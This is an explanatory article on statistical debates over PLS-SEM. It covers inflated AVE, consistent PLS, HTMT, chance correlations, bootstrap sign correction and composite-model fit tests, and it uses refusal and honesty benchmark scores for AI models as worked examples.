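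Guenther and colleagues also make a more philosophical argument for applying the reflective criteria to composites. Researchers call measurement "reflective" when they assume that the construct causes its indicators. Critics equate this assumption with the common factor model, but Guenther and colleagues treat it as a decision about the concept, separate from the choice of statistical model. They also reason that factors and composites are both stand-ins for something nobody can observe.

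If they are right, the reported AVE is the share of the indicators' total variance that the composite accounts for, and 57% is the correct figure for the refusal tests. But this figure doesn't show that the tests measure the same thing, which is what users infer from it. Fornell and Larcker defined AVE by comparing the variance a construct captures with the variance due to measurement error, and a composite has no separate error term. Even two unrelated indicators would have an AVE of 50%. A high AVE shows only that the composite summarizes its indicators well. AVE also can't settle whether a composite can represent a construct at all.

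They argue that the inflation is too small to matter in practice. They cite simulations in which PLS-SEM loadings were too high by 0.07 on average and by about 0.1 with three indicators, and a comparison on real data in which the average difference from covariance-based SEM was 0.05. They then examined 1,825 AVE values from articles in leading marketing journals between 2011 and 2020. Adding 0.05 to the usual loading threshold raises the AVE threshold from 0.50 to 0.573, and 87% of the constructs would still pass.

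An allowance of 0.05 is too small for the constructs they studied, which averaged 3.85 indicators. With that many indicators, the formula turns a true AVE of 0.50 into 0.63, not the 0.573 that the allowance implies. The refusal tests, with a true AVE of 0.36, would pass even the stricter threshold, because their reported AVE is 0.5733.

Guenther and colleagues' argument is stronger for the typical published construct. The average AVE in their collection is 0.722, which corresponds to a true value of about 0.62 with 3.85 indicators, so most of these measures probably deserved to pass. But journals mainly publish constructs that have already met the thresholds, so the collection provides little evidence of how often the criteria would reject a bad measure, which a check on a new safety metric must do.

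### The condition that dropped out

Guenther and colleagues add that the difference from covariance-based SEM shrinks as the numbers of indicators and cases grow. Wold called this property "consistency at large", and it requires both numbers to grow. *Beware of the Woozle effect and belief perseverance in the PLS-SEM literature!* (Henseler, Lee and colleagues, 2024) traces how later writers dropped the condition about indicators. Wold wrote that a researcher needs reliable data on many indicators for each construct, and he reckoned that getting within two decimal places of the true value would take more than 20. An influential 1982 article recommended Mode A for reflective indicators without explaining the condition, and a later textbook stated that PLS-SEM estimates reflective models "without any limitations".

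The title refers to a story in which Winnie-the-Pooh and Piglet follow their own footprints in a circle, believing they are tracking an animal called a Woozle. Henseler and colleagues compare this to a claim that gains credibility because people keep citing it. They conclude that PLS-SEM is unsuitable for reflective measurement. In their view, researchers who use it that way are acting as though a false claim were true, which is a mark of pseudoscience.

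The quotations they collected support the history, and the algebra supports the main technical point. The psychological explanation, that proponents cling to a belief against the evidence, is harder to establish from citations. It also does not fit well with the tutorial by Cheah and colleagues, in which textbook authors state the bias openly and teach a correction for it.

### Consistent partial least squares

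Dijkstra and Henseler (2015) developed that correction in *Consistent Partial Least Squares Path Modeling*. If the factor model is right and the number of cases is unlimited, Mode A weights are proportional to the true loadings, so only the scale has to be estimated. Consistent PLS chooses the scale so that the products of the loadings match the observed correlations between different indicators. It leaves out each indicator's correlation with itself, the source of the inflation.

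Let w be the column of Mode A weights, scaled so that the composite has variance 1, and let S be the correlation matrix of the construct's indicators. The reliability of the composite is

ρA = (w′w)² × [w′(S − diag(S))w] / [w′(ww′ − diag(ww′))w]

where diag keeps only the diagonal of a matrix. The corrected loadings are

λ = w√ρA / (w′w)

The program corrects the correlation between two composites by dividing it by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. It then uses the corrected correlations in the regressions.

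In the six-test example, each weight is 1/√5.16 = 0.440, so w′w is 0.581. The two bracketed terms are 0.4186 and 0.2254, and ρA is 0.581² × 0.4186 / 0.2254 = 0.628. The correction recovers the true value of each loading, 0.440 × √0.628 / 0.581 = 0.60, and the true correlation between refusal and honesty, 0.188 / 0.628 = 0.30.

The correction also changes the estimated effects between variables. In the invented trust study, a marketing tactic had a true effect of +0.15 on buyers' intention to buy again. Buyers who had encountered the tactic also trusted the supplier less. Because the trust score contained error, it did not fully account for this difference. PLS-SEM underestimated the effect of trust by 38% and estimated the tactic's effect as negative, while consistent PLS recovered the correct signs and sizes.

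Dijkstra and Henseler also ran a larger simulation with five constructs and 1,000 data sets per condition. Two of the predictors correlated at 0.70. The table gives the results for two of the paths, with 500 cases and normally distributed data.

| Method | Average estimate when the true path is 0 | Samples in which it was significant | Average estimate when the true path is 0.22 | Samples in which it was significant |
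|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLS-SEM | 0.162 | 92.5% | 0.008 | 5.5% |
| Sum scores | 0.168 | 94.9% | −0.002 | 5.2% |
| Consistent PLS | −0.004 | 4.4% | 0.225 | 83.9% |
| Covariance-based SEM (maximum likelihood) | −0.005 | 5.1% | 0.226 | 87.2% |

PLS-SEM almost always found an effect where there was none and missed the real one. Sum scores performed just as badly because they contain the same kind of error. With consistent PLS, the false-positive rate was close to the intended 5%.

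The correction works much less well in small samples. With 100 cases and normal data, consistent PLS detected a true path of 0.35 in 56.8% of samples, compared with 80.6% for ordinary PLS-SEM and 91.4% for maximum likelihood. With non-normal data, these rates fell to 24.9%, 62.6% and 87.2%. With 500 non-normal cases, however, maximum likelihood found the nonexistent path significant in 11.3% of samples, compared with 3.5% for consistent PLS. A researcher with a few dozen AI models would have fewer cases than the smallest sample in the simulation.

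The corrected loadings can also be unstable. Cheah and colleagues applied consistent PLS to 400 simulated employee surveys designed to meet the assumptions of factor-based SEM. The four loadings for organizational commitment ranged from 0.427 to 0.958, and one loading for attitudes toward coworkers was 0.993, which implies almost no measurement error in that question. The confidence intervals for the loadings were much wider than those from other methods. Cheah and colleagues also warn that the usual checks of predictive accuracy, which are part of PLS-SEM's appeal, are not readily applicable after the correction.

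Even their own results table seems to mix corrected and uncorrected figures. The published loadings imply composite reliabilities between 0.83 and 0.89 for the five constructs, but the table gives values between 0.89 and 0.93, very close to what uncorrected loadings would produce. All five constructs pass with either set of values, but that column could mislead a user who relied on it for a weaker measure.

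Henseler and Schuberth (2023), in *Partial least squares as a tool for scientific inquiry*, agree with critics that much of the PLS literature promotes a mismatch between the model and the estimation method, but they object to those who also reject useful variants of PLS. Consistent PLS supports their case when the factor model is right and the sample is large. However, its formula can't show that the factor model is right. Dijkstra and Henseler themselves say that calculating ρA makes no sense for composites, because the correlations among a composite's indicators carry no information about error.

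### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) is a simpler way to check discriminant validity, and it needs no PLS estimates. It is the average correlation between indicators of different constructs, divided by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each construct:

HTMT = (average correlation between constructs) / √(average within the first × average within the second)

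For refusal and honesty, this ratio is 0.108 / 0.36 = 0.30, the true correlation between the factors. If all six tests measured one attribute, it would be 0.36 / 0.36 = 1. Users usually want a ratio below 0.85 or 0.90, so they would notice the duplication that the Fornell-Larcker rule missed. Randomly assigned indicators should also tend to produce ratios near 1, since the correlations between the groups would be about as strong as those within them.

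The HTMT ratio equals the correlation between the factors only if the indicators of each construct have equal loadings. A later version, HTMT2, relaxes this assumption. Rönkkö and colleagues consider HTMT less reliable in general than confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a structure specified in advance, but they consider the two comparable under ideal conditions.

HTMT also depends on the factor model. Henseler and colleagues constructed two composites that correlated at exactly 0.7, each with three indicators that correlated at 0.5 with one another. HTMT was 0.93, so a researcher would have concluded that the two composites were practically the same. Guenther and colleagues are right that PLS-SEM does not distort this ratio, but the example is a reason not to use it on composites.

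HTMT also cannot detect when a researcher has wrongly combined two constructs. It compares only groups of indicators assigned to different constructs, so if refusal and honesty tests are both assigned to a single "safety" construct, HTMT produces no ratio between them.

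## Chance correlations, contaminated tests and false positives

Measurement error weakens the relations between composites, and consistent PLS corrects for this. It does not correct for capitalization on chance, which usually makes relations look stronger than they are. This second error occurs because the weights in PLS-SEM adapt to accidental correlations in the sample.

### Two errors in one path coefficient

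A path coefficient is the estimated effect of one construct on another. With only two constructs, it equals the correlation between their composites. Measurement error weakens this correlation, an effect called attenuation, by multiplying the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. In the six-test example, attenuation reduces a true correlation of 0.3 to 0.188, and adding more cases does not correct this.

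Capitalization on chance depends on the number of cases. In a sample of 100 AI models, the correlation between a refusal test and an honesty test varies around its true value of 0.108 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If chance raises the correlation between R1 and H1 by 0.1, lowers the one between R2 and H2 by 0.1, and changes nothing else, the two changes cancel out under unit weights and the composites still correlate at 0.188. Mode A gives more weight to the pair that happens to correlate strongly, with weights in the ratio 1.41 : 0.77 : 1. The composites' correlation rises by 10%, to 0.207, while the refusal factor's share of its composite's variance falls from 62.8% to 61.4%. If chance had instead lowered the first correlation and raised the second, Mode A would have given R2 and H2 the most weight and raised the composites' correlation just as much.

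Rönkkö and colleagues simulated the effect of chance correlations in 2016, using two constructs with three indicators each. They varied the true correlation between the constructs from 0 to 0.65 and drew 1,000 samples of 100 cases at each value. Maximum likelihood estimates were correct on average. Unit weights gave estimates that were too low, as the attenuation formula predicts. The PLS estimates had the same bias, but chance also pushed them away from zero, most noticeably when the true correlation was weak.

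When the true correlation was near zero, the distribution of PLS estimates had two peaks, one positive and one negative. The algorithm finds weights that strengthen whatever small correlation the unit-weighted composites happen to have in a sample, whether positive or negative.

To confirm the cause, Rönkkö's *The Effects of Chance Correlations on Partial Least Squares Path Modeling* (2014) compared estimates from data with and without chance correlations. Removing the chance correlations eliminated the inflation in PLS-SEM but hardly changed the results from unit weights or maximum likelihood.

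### Why the two errors do not cancel

Some proponents argue that the inflation is an advantage because it offsets attenuation in small samples. Goodhue, Lewis and Thompson (2015) tested this in *PLS Pluses and Minuses In Path Estimation Accuracy*. They simulated two constructs with four indicators each and a true path of 0.35, using 500 samples per condition. With 4,000 cases, PLS-SEM and sum scores both gave about 0.29. As samples shrank, the sum-score estimate stayed there, but the PLS estimate rose. It passed the true value at about 60 cases and was too high at 50.

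A researcher with 60 cases would therefore have got the right answer only because two errors happened to cancel out. At 100 cases, the PLS estimate was about 0.32. Correcting it for attenuation raised it to about 0.38, because the correction removed only one of the two errors. Applying the same correction to sum scores gave an estimate within 0.005 of the true value.

Goodhue and colleagues also separated the effect of chance from the benefit of giving better indicators more weight. With 4,000 cases, chance has almost no influence, so any advantage PLS has over sum scores must come from better weights.

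| Loadings | True path | Sum scores, 4,000 cases | PLS-SEM, 4,000 cases | PLS-SEM, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.308 | 0.314 | 0.331 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.440 | 0.447 | 0.462 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.280 | 0.286 | 0.323 |

In the last row, which they consider closest to typical research, attenuation lowers the sum-score estimate by 0.070. Better weights raise the estimate by 0.006, and chance raises it by another 0.037 in the smaller samples. The effect of chance was about half as large when each construct had two paths instead of one.

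In *Rejoinder* (Rönkkö, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the critics use the same reasoning to answer a later defence of the method. They discuss simulations in which PLS estimates were closer to the true values than estimates from sum scores, but this advantage disappeared as the samples grew. It should have remained if it had come from more reliable composites.

Attenuation and inflation by chance both seem to be present in a 2009 simulation by Reinartz, Haenlein and Henseler that had six constructs and nine paths. Henseler and colleagues themselves list this simulation, although defenders object that critics rely on unrealistic models with only two constructs. According to Rönkkö and colleagues, the estimates were on average 19% too low for strong paths (0.5), 8% too low for the medium path (0.3) and 6% too high for weak paths (0.15). Attenuation lowers a strong correlation by more than a weak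 one, while chance inflates weak ones the most. The strong paths were actually 3.3 times as large as the weak ones, but their average estimates were only about 2.5 times as large.

The errors can be small when the measures are very reliable. The bias in the 2009 simulation was trivial when each construct had eight indicators with loadings of 0.9. Each score had a reliability of about 0.97, so almost any set of weights would have produced little bias.

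Chance can distort results even when PLS scores are almost identical to unit-weighted sums. In *On the Adoption of Partial Least Squares in Psychological Research*, Rönkkö, McIntosh and Antonakis reanalyzed a study of conscientiousness and students' grades. Every PLS composite correlated with its unit-weighted counterpart at 0.976 or more, but the correlation between conscientiousness and organization was 24% higher with PLS weights (0.269) than with unit weights (0.217). They calculated that better reliability could explain a difference of at most 2.6%, which supports their argument about chance. The result also counts against the composite equivalence index that some of the same critics later proposed, because all these scores would pass its threshold of 0.95.

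Chance correlations can be sizable in AI benchmark studies. If two scores are unrelated and the AI models are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the sample correlation is about 0.11 with the 81 models that Stewart and colleagues compared, 0.14 with Desai and colleagues' 53, and 0.29 with Khan and Hadfield-Menell's 13. PLS-SEM applied to data of this size would calculate its weights from correlations that contain a good deal of noise.

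### A scale made of dice

Rönkkö and colleagues added three simulated dice questions to the mobile phone survey, which changed the weights of the satisfaction questions. The weights of the dice questions changed too. They had simulated one roll for each customer and added a separate roll to it for each dice question. The dice questions therefore correlated with one another, as real survey questions do, and were equally good measures of the shared roll.

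| | Die joined to loyalty | Die between satisfaction and loyalty | Die joined to satisfaction | Unit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of dice question 1 | 0.972 | 0.340 | −0.302 | 0.407 |
| Weight of dice question 2 | 0.255 | 0.428 | 0.826 | 0.407 |
| Weight of dice question 3 | −0.275 | 0.450 | 0.465 | 0.407 |
| Correlation of die with satisfaction | 0.012 | −0.160 | −0.044 | −0.009 |
| Correlation of die with loyalty | −0.088 | −0.109 | 0.023 | −0.048 |

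The first dice question had the largest weight in one model and a negative weight in another. Whenever a path connected the die to a construct, their correlation was further from zero than it was with unit weights.

Hair and colleagues respond with a demonstration in which random numbers distort the equal-weights estimate instead. They added three questions with random answers to the satisfaction construct. PLS-SEM still estimated the effect of satisfaction on loyalty at 0.489, the same as without the added questions. With equal weights, the estimate fell to 0.133. The PLS loadings of the added questions were close to zero, which would have alerted a researcher to the problem.

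Both demonstrations are correct. Satisfaction is strongly related to its neighbours in the diagram, so the algorithm can identify which questions carry information about it. With the die, the algorithm has only noise to work with, because the die is unrelated to any other variable. As with the odd loyalty question, a factor analysis would reveal the random questions before anyone gave them equal weights.

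### Contaminated tests

A larger sample reduces capitalization on chance, but it does not help when a test measures a second construct as well as the intended one. Factor analysts call this a cross-loading. For example, a refusal test might also measure general capability if a model has to be fairly capable to recognize a disguised harmful request.

Suppose that R1 has a loading of 0.3 on general capability in addition to its loading of 0.6 on refusal. R2 and R3 measure only refusal. Three knowledge tests replace the honesty tests, with loadings of 0.6 on capability, and the two factors correlate at 0.3. R1 then correlates with each knowledge test at

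0.6 × (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.288

while R2 and R3 still correlate with them at 0.108. Mode A sets the weights in the same proportion, 2.67 : 1 : 1, so the contaminated test counts for more than the two clean ones together.

The contamination raises the correlation between the refusal and knowledge composites from 0.188 to 0.287 with unit weights and 0.344 with Mode A. The unit-weight figure is close to the true correlation of 0.3 only because contamination happens to offset attenuation. Testing more AI models would not improve either figure. The Mode A score is also less suitable to publish as "refusal" because it reflects more capability.

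The same thing happens in the corporate reputation survey. In a factor analysis by Rönkkö and colleagues, one of the three competence questions loaded only 0.30 on competence but 0.41 on likeability. The other two loaded 0.78 and 0.83 on competence and almost zero on likeability. PLS-SEM still gave the contaminated question the highest weight, 0.539, while the others got 0.343 and 0.323. Compared with unit weights, the PLS-SEM weights raised the estimated effect of competence on satisfaction from 0.122 to 0.152 and slightly lowered that of likeability.

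They then deliberately contaminated one of the likeability questions by adding each customer's average loyalty answer to it. With unit weights, the estimated effect of likeability on loyalty rose by about 60%, from 0.333 to 0.535. With PLS weights, it rose by about 80%, from 0.331 to 0.599. Most of the inflation therefore came from the contaminated question itself, and the PLS weights increased it further.

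Hair and colleagues agree that cross-loadings cause problems, but say bad results are unsurprising because cross-loadings violate a documented assumption of the method. They add that PLS-SEM does allow errors to correlate among indicators of the same construct. The critics' *Rejoinder* had already described cross-loadings and correlated errors between constructs as virtually inevitable in real data. If so, the method's assumption seldom holds, and researchers need to look for contaminated tests before they calculate any weights.

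### Testing whether a path is zero

The standard error of a path coefficient measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. PLS-SEM has no general formula for it, so the software estimates it by bootstrapping. The software draws a new sample of the same size from the existing cases, with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates the coefficient, and repeats both steps hundreds or thousands of times. The standard deviation of these coefficients is the estimated standard error.

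The usual test divides the original coefficient by this standard error and compares the ratio with Student's t distribution. Users call the path statistically significant if a ratio at least that far from zero would occur in fewer than 5% of samples when the true path is zero. When the true path is zero, a significant result is a false positive, or Type I error, and the test should produce one in 5% of samples.

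Researchers often choose PLS-SEM because it makes few assumptions about the distribution of the data, but the t test of its estimates assumes that they are normally distributed. When the true relation is zero, the distribution of PLS estimates can have two peaks, so there is no general reason for the ratio of an estimate to its standard error to follow a t distribution.

The degrees of freedom, which determine the shape of the t distribution, are another problem. In ordinary regression they equal the number of cases minus the number of predictors minus one. Rönkkö and colleagues point out that one influential guide to PLS-SEM bases them on the number of bootstrap samples instead. For a study of 30 AI models with three predictors, the regression rule gives 26 degrees of freedom, and the t statistic must exceed 2.06 to be significant. With 5,000 bootstrap samples, the guide's rule lowers this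 threshold to 1.96. Taking more bootstrap samples therefore makes the test easier to pass, even though the study still has only 30 cases. Bootstrapping also works best in large samples, so it can't reliably make up for a small one.

An alternative to using the t distribution is a percentile interval, which contains the middle 95% of the bootstrap estimates. A path is significant if this interval excludes zero. Rönkkö and colleagues compared the two methods in 1,000 samples of 100 cases, with 500 bootstrap samples from each. They used two unrelated constructs, so every significant result was a false positive.

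| Test | Expected false positives | No sign correction | Individual sign correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| t test, p < 0.10 | 100 | 101 | 957 |
| t test, p < 0.05 | 50 | 73 | 880 |
| t test, p < 0.01 | 10 | 37 | 597 |
| t test, p < 0.001 | 1 | 20 | 215 |
| 95% percentile interval | 50 | 60 | 1,000 |

Without a sign correction, the t test was only somewhat too lenient at the usual 5% level, but at the strictest level it produced twenty times as many false positives as it should have. A very small p-value from this test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The percentile interval did better, with 60 false positives where 50 were expected, a difference that chance could explain. Among other bootstrap intervals, the common "basic" type gave 444 false positives, and one that adjusts for bias and skew gave 12.

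### The sign correction

The last column of the table shows the effect of the individual sign correction, an option in some PLS software. The sign of a composite is arbitrary, so a path can change sign between bootstrap samples merely because a composite has flipped. These flips increase the standard error. The correction removes them by giving every bootstrap estimate the same sign as the original estimate.

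The sign correction also removes sign changes that reflect real uncertainty. If the original estimate is 0.11, every bootstrap estimate becomes positive, so a percentile interval can never include zero. All 1,000 samples therefore gave a false positive. A milder version, which flips the signs of whole constructs instead of individual estimates, gave about the same results as no correction.

The study of students' grades shows how this can mislead researchers. The path from conscientiousness to grades was 0.112, with a p-value of 0.265, so the t test found no clear effect. But after the correction, the bootstrap estimates stopped at zero. Rönkkö and colleagues note that the researchers would have kept every path in their original model if they had relied on these intervals.

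A 2009 guide by Henseler, Ringle and Sinkovics recommended the correction. In 2016, Henseler and two other colleagues wrote that researchers should consider it deprecated. In *Rejoinder*, the critics say they know of no other publication that disowned it and do not know how many researchers heeded the warning. Anyone who relies on an older PLS-SEM study should therefore check which option it used.

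### How often PLS-SEM finds an effect that isn't there

Hair and colleagues defend the method mainly by arguing that critics generalize from extreme cases and neglect the Type I error rate, which matters more in practice than an inflated estimate. If a random construct gets a somewhat larger coefficient that is still statistically insignificant, the researcher will not claim an effect.

They checked this for the dice. With 10,000 bootstrap samples and percentile intervals, no path to or from the die was significant in any of the three diagrams. They then generated new data 10,000 times for each diagram. The test found a false effect about 5% of the time, as it should, and in some cases less often. The average path coefficient for the die was close to zero, so they concluded that chance correlations caused no bias.

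The conclusion about bias doesn't follow, because when the true value is zero, chance pushes some estimates up and others down, so the average can be zero even if most individual estimates are too far from it. But the error rate is good evidence. Bootstrapping also captures this extra spread, so the percentile interval widens. The critics' own result for percentile intervals, 60 false positives in 1,000 samples, also supports this. Hair and colleagues are right about the percentile interval, and the critics are right about the t test and the individual sign correction.

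The 5% rate applies only to a construct that is unrelated to everything else in the model. In Dijkstra and Henseler's simulation, where two predictors overlapped, attenuation led PLS-SEM to a false positive in more than 90% of samples. A test with a correct error rate for dice can therefore still produce many false positives when two safety constructs overlap.

Hair and colleagues argue that theory should keep unrelated constructs out of a model, and they cite a review of information systems research that found no model with such a construct. This is a reasonable defence for a customer survey, where researchers choose constructs because they expect them to be related. But Hair and colleagues go too far when they say that PLS-SEM inflates path coefficients only if the constructs are perfectly uncorrelated, because Goodhue and colleagues found inflation with true paths of 0.35 and 0.50.

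Rönkkö and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of the argument about extreme cases by pointing out that researchers can't know in advance whether their constructs are weakly related, since finding out is often the purpose of the study. This reply is especially strong for safety metrics, because a developer who checks discriminant validity hopes to find that refusal is only weakly related to general knowledge. If it is, PLS-SEM has to estimate its weights from weakly related constructs, which is where it works worst.

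The number of paths matters too. Hair and colleagues commend the critics' advice to avoid chain-like models, where an outcome is related to only one other construct. But Goodhue and colleagues found that many models published in a leading information systems journal had at least one construct with a single path.

The two sides also agree more than they used to about small samples. Rönkkö and colleagues trace PLS-SEM's reputation for handling them to a 1980 conference presentation in which Wold analyzed 27 variables with 10 observations, without claiming that the estimates were accurate. Hair and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have misused PLS-SEM in studies with too few cases because it generally produces a solution anyway, but they blame the design of those studies rather than the method.

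## Whether the analysis can show that a construct exists

PLS-SEM software calculates loadings, reliabilities and p-values on the assumption that the user's path diagram is correct. A researcher who doubts that refusal is a single attribute has to test the diagram itself. This is usually done by working out a pattern that the correlations must follow if the model is true, called a testable restriction, and checking whether they follow it. A model without testable restrictions fits any data, so its good fit is not evidence for the model.

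### Counting the restrictions

Six tests have 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 correlations. The two-factor model explains them with seven numbers: six loadings and the correlation between the factors. This leaves 15 − 7 = 8 restrictions.

All eight depend on the correlations between refusal tests and honesty tests. The three refusal tests have three correlations with one another and three unknown loadings, so the loadings can adapt to the correlations. For R1,

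λ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

which gives 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.36 = 0.36, the correct value. Almost any three positive correlations would have given some answer. A developer with only three refusal benchmarks therefore can't test whether they share a factor. The honesty tests have the same problem. But once the six loadings are known, the nine correlations between the two sets depend on just one more number, the correlation between the factors. One of the nine is enough to determine it, and the other eight can contradict the model.

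A composite model is less demanding. As Henseler and colleagues explain, it lets the indicators of one composite correlate freely with one another. It restricts only the correlations between sets, because the composites must fully account for them. Each of these nine correlations must equal the product of two numbers, one for the refusal test and one for the honesty test. Each test has its own number, which makes six, but doubling the refusal numbers and halving the honesty numbers leaves every product the same, so only five are free. The model therefore has 9 − 5 = 4 restrictions.

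| | Two factors | Two composites |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations to explain | 15 | 15 |
| Correlations within sets left free | 0 | 6 |
| Other free numbers | 7 | 5 |
| Testable restrictions | 8 | 4 |

In general, two composites with k and m indicators have (k − 1)(m − 1) restrictions. Each says that two products must be equal, for example

r(R1, H1) × r(R2, H2) = r(R1, H2) × r(R2, H1)

The original six-test table satisfies this. If a shared prompt template raises the correlation between R1 and H1 to 0.208, the left side becomes 0.022 and the right side stays at 0.012, so even the composite model is wrong.

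The factor model has the same four restrictions and four more. The extra four require a test's strength relative to the others in its set to be the same whether it is judged by correlations within the set or by correlations with the other set. This matters for R1, the contaminated refusal test, which also measured general capability. R1 correlates at 0.288 with every knowledge test, while R2 and R3 correlate with them at 0.108. Each row of correlations between the two sets is a multiple of the others, so the composite model fits perfectly. But R1 correlates with R2 and R3 at 0.414, and they correlate with each other at 0.36. R1 therefore looks 0.414 / 0.36 = 1.15 times as strong as the other refusal tests when judged within the set, but 0.288 / 0.108 = 2.67 times as strong when judged by the knowledge tests. The factor model can't fit both ratios, so a test of its fit could reveal the contamination.

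If the three refusal tests were uncorrelated with one another but each still correlated at 0.108 with every honesty test, the composite model would reproduce these correlations exactly, although no common factor could. The fit of a composite model therefore provides no evidence about whether its indicators have a common cause.

The usual PLS-SEM checklist tests neither set of restrictions. Guenther and colleagues list its measurement criteria as indicator reliability, three estimates of internal consistency, average variance extracted (AVE) and HTMT. Each is a summary statistic compared with a threshold. AVE would still expose the three uncorrelated refusal tests, but it is inflated, so many less extreme cases pass. Rönkkö and colleagues write that some introductory texts wrongly present AVE or composite reliability as a test of whether indicators measure a single construct.

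### A missing path in a published study

An untested restriction can change a study's conclusion. Peng and Lai (2012) used PLS-SEM to analyze the survey of manufacturers in which trust scores changed so much between path diagrams. They concluded that a company's trust in its suppliers affects customer satisfaction only by improving operational performance, which is called full mediation. Full mediation implies that the correlation between trust and satisfaction equals the correlation between trust and performance times the correlation between performance and satisfaction.

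Rönkkö and colleagues fitted the same model to the 266 observations by maximum likelihood and applied a chi-square test. The test statistic grows with the gap between the observed data and what the model implies. If the model is correct, the statistic should be close to the number of restrictions, which was 74. It was 173.7, and a correct model would produce a value that large in fewer than one in 1,000 samples. Corrections for sample size and non-normal data made little difference.

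The diagnostics suggested that the misfit came from the relation between trust and satisfaction. When Rönkkö and colleagues added a direct path between them, its coefficient was 0.479 and chi-square fell to 117.5 on 73 restrictions. Adding an unnecessary path would lower chi-square by only about 1 on average, so the claim of full mediation was almost certainly wrong. But the revised model still failed the test, so 0.479 is a doubtful estimate of the direct effect.

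When Rönkkö and colleagues added the missing path to the PLS model, its estimated coefficient was 0.370, compared with 0.094 for the effect of performance. But someone had to think of adding it, because the standard output gave no sign that it was missing. Rönkkö and colleagues quote a 2014 textbook by leading proponents of the method, which concedes that its "use for theory testing and confirmation is limited" because it lacks an adequate measure of overall fit.

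### Tests for composite models

Some proponents have since developed such a measure. *Confirmatory Composite Analysis* (Schuberth, Henseler and Dijkstra, 2018) describes a test of the restrictions on a composite model.

1. The program estimates the composites and calculates the correlations that the model implies.
2. It measures the distance between these and the observed correlations.
3. It transforms the data so that the model fits them exactly.
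4. It draws bootstrap samples from the transformed data, refits the model to each and records the distance. These distances show how much misfit chance alone produces.
5. It rejects the model if the original distance is larger than, say, 95% of the bootstrap distances.

One common measure of distance is the standardized root mean square residual (SRMR). For K indicators with observed correlations s and implied correlations σ,

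SRMR = √[2 Σ(s − σ)² / (K(K + 1))]

where the sum counts each pair of indicators once. Researchers also use SRMR without the bootstrap and accept a model if it is below 0.08 or 0.10. These cutoffs come from work on factor models, and Schuberth and colleagues warn that nobody has established whether they suit composites. They can also hide a local problem. If a model of the six tests missed the correlation between R1 and H1 by 0.1 and got everything else right, SRMR would be √(0.01 / 21) = 0.022.

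Henseler and colleagues measured how well the bootstrap test and SRMR detect errors. They simulated four true structures, with 500 samples of 100 cases each, and always fitted a model with two constructs and three indicators per construct. The table shows how often each criterion accepted that model.

| True structure | Composite reliability | AVE | Bootstrap test | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the fitted model | 97.4% | 97.0% | 95.6% | 100% |
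| Two indicators in the wrong constructs | 77.0% | 33.0% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Three constructs instead of two | 11.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| One construct instead of two | 100% | 100% | 95.6% | 100% |

The new tests are clearly better than the old criteria at detecting misplaced indicators, but none of the criteria detects when the two constructs are really one. Covariance-based SEM did no better in that case, where its chi-square test did not reject the model in 93.2% of the samples that gave a solution. The fitted model isn't wrong there, because it can describe a single construct by setting the correlation between its two constructs to 1. A good overall fit therefore doesn't show that refusal and honesty are distinct, and a researcher who wants to know has to examine the estimated correlation between them.

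All four structures in this simulation consisted of common factors. The correct one passed the composite test because a factor model satisfies every restriction of the corresponding composite model. A structure can therefore pass the test whether its constructs are common factors or composites.

The errors in the table were also large. Schuberth and colleagues simulated a smaller error in a model with three composites, where a single correlation was 0.25 instead of the 0.084 the model implied. They drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes between 50 and 1,450 cases. The test often missed the error with up to 350 cases and almost always detected it with more than 1,050. The larger benchmark studies have 53 or 81 AI models, so a composite model with an error of this size could easily pass the test.

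Very large samples create the opposite problem. If every model is only an approximation, an exact test will reject all of them once the sample is large enough, however small their errors. Schuberth, Rademaker and Henseler (2023), in *Assessing the overall fit of composite models estimated by partial least squares*, discuss this objection and recommend using fit indices such as SRMR alongside the test. That is reasonable, but researchers must then again decide which cutoff to use.

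### Prediction as a criterion

Other proponents doubt that PLS-SEM needs a test of fit. They see it as a method for prediction and would judge a model by how well it predicts new cases. To test this, a researcher estimates the model on part of the data, uses it to predict the rest and measures the errors. This guards against capitalization on chance, because accidental correlations in one part of the data are unlikely to recur in the other.

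Schuberth, Rademaker and Henseler accept prediction as a criterion when a researcher only wants accurate forecasts and can treat the model as a black box. They consider a test of fit essential for explaining the data, because that requires knowing whether the model describes the process behind the data. Rönkkö and colleagues make a similar point and note that a wrong model sometimes predicts better than the correct one.

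The contaminated refusal test shows how this can happen. If all three refusal tests are clean, the refusal composite explains 0.188² = 3.5% of the variance in the knowledge composite. If R1 also measures capability, it explains 0.344² = 11.8% with Mode A weights. The contamination is a stable property of the test, so the predictive advantage would persist in new AI models. A developer who chose between the two versions of R1 by predictive accuracy would choose the contaminated one.

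A regulator who only wants to screen AI models could still judge a score by how well it predicts outcomes, but those outcomes would have to be real incidents after release.

### Concepts made by combining parts

Defenders of PLS-SEM mainly argue that critics judge it by the wrong model. People create some concepts by combining parts, so the indicators of those concepts have no common cause. On this view, a composite is what the researcher wants to study, not a poor estimate of a hidden factor.

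*Estimation issues with PLS and CBSEM* (Sarstedt, Hair and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the perceived cost of switching banks. One team asked customers three general questions, such as whether changing banks would be a hassle. The answers reflect one overall impression, so dropping a question would hardly change what the scale measures. Another team defined the cost as a combination of six components, including lost benefits, lost personal relationships and the effort of setting up a new account. A customer can face a high cost on one component and a low cost on another, and dropping a component changes the concept.

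A safety index may be like the second team's measure. A developer might define "overall safety" as the average of scores for refusing weapons requests, protecting private data and resisting manipulation. These abilities need not rise and fall together, so weak correlations between them would not be a defect. Rejecting the index because a factor model didn't fit would make little sense.

Defenders add that factor models seldom fit anyway. Henseler and colleagues cite 72 articles that tested common factor models, published in four leading management journals in 2012. In more than 90% of these articles, every such model had to be rejected. Guenther and colleagues suggest that one psychological reason is that people often form an attitude on the spot from whatever comes to mind, instead of recalling a fixed one.

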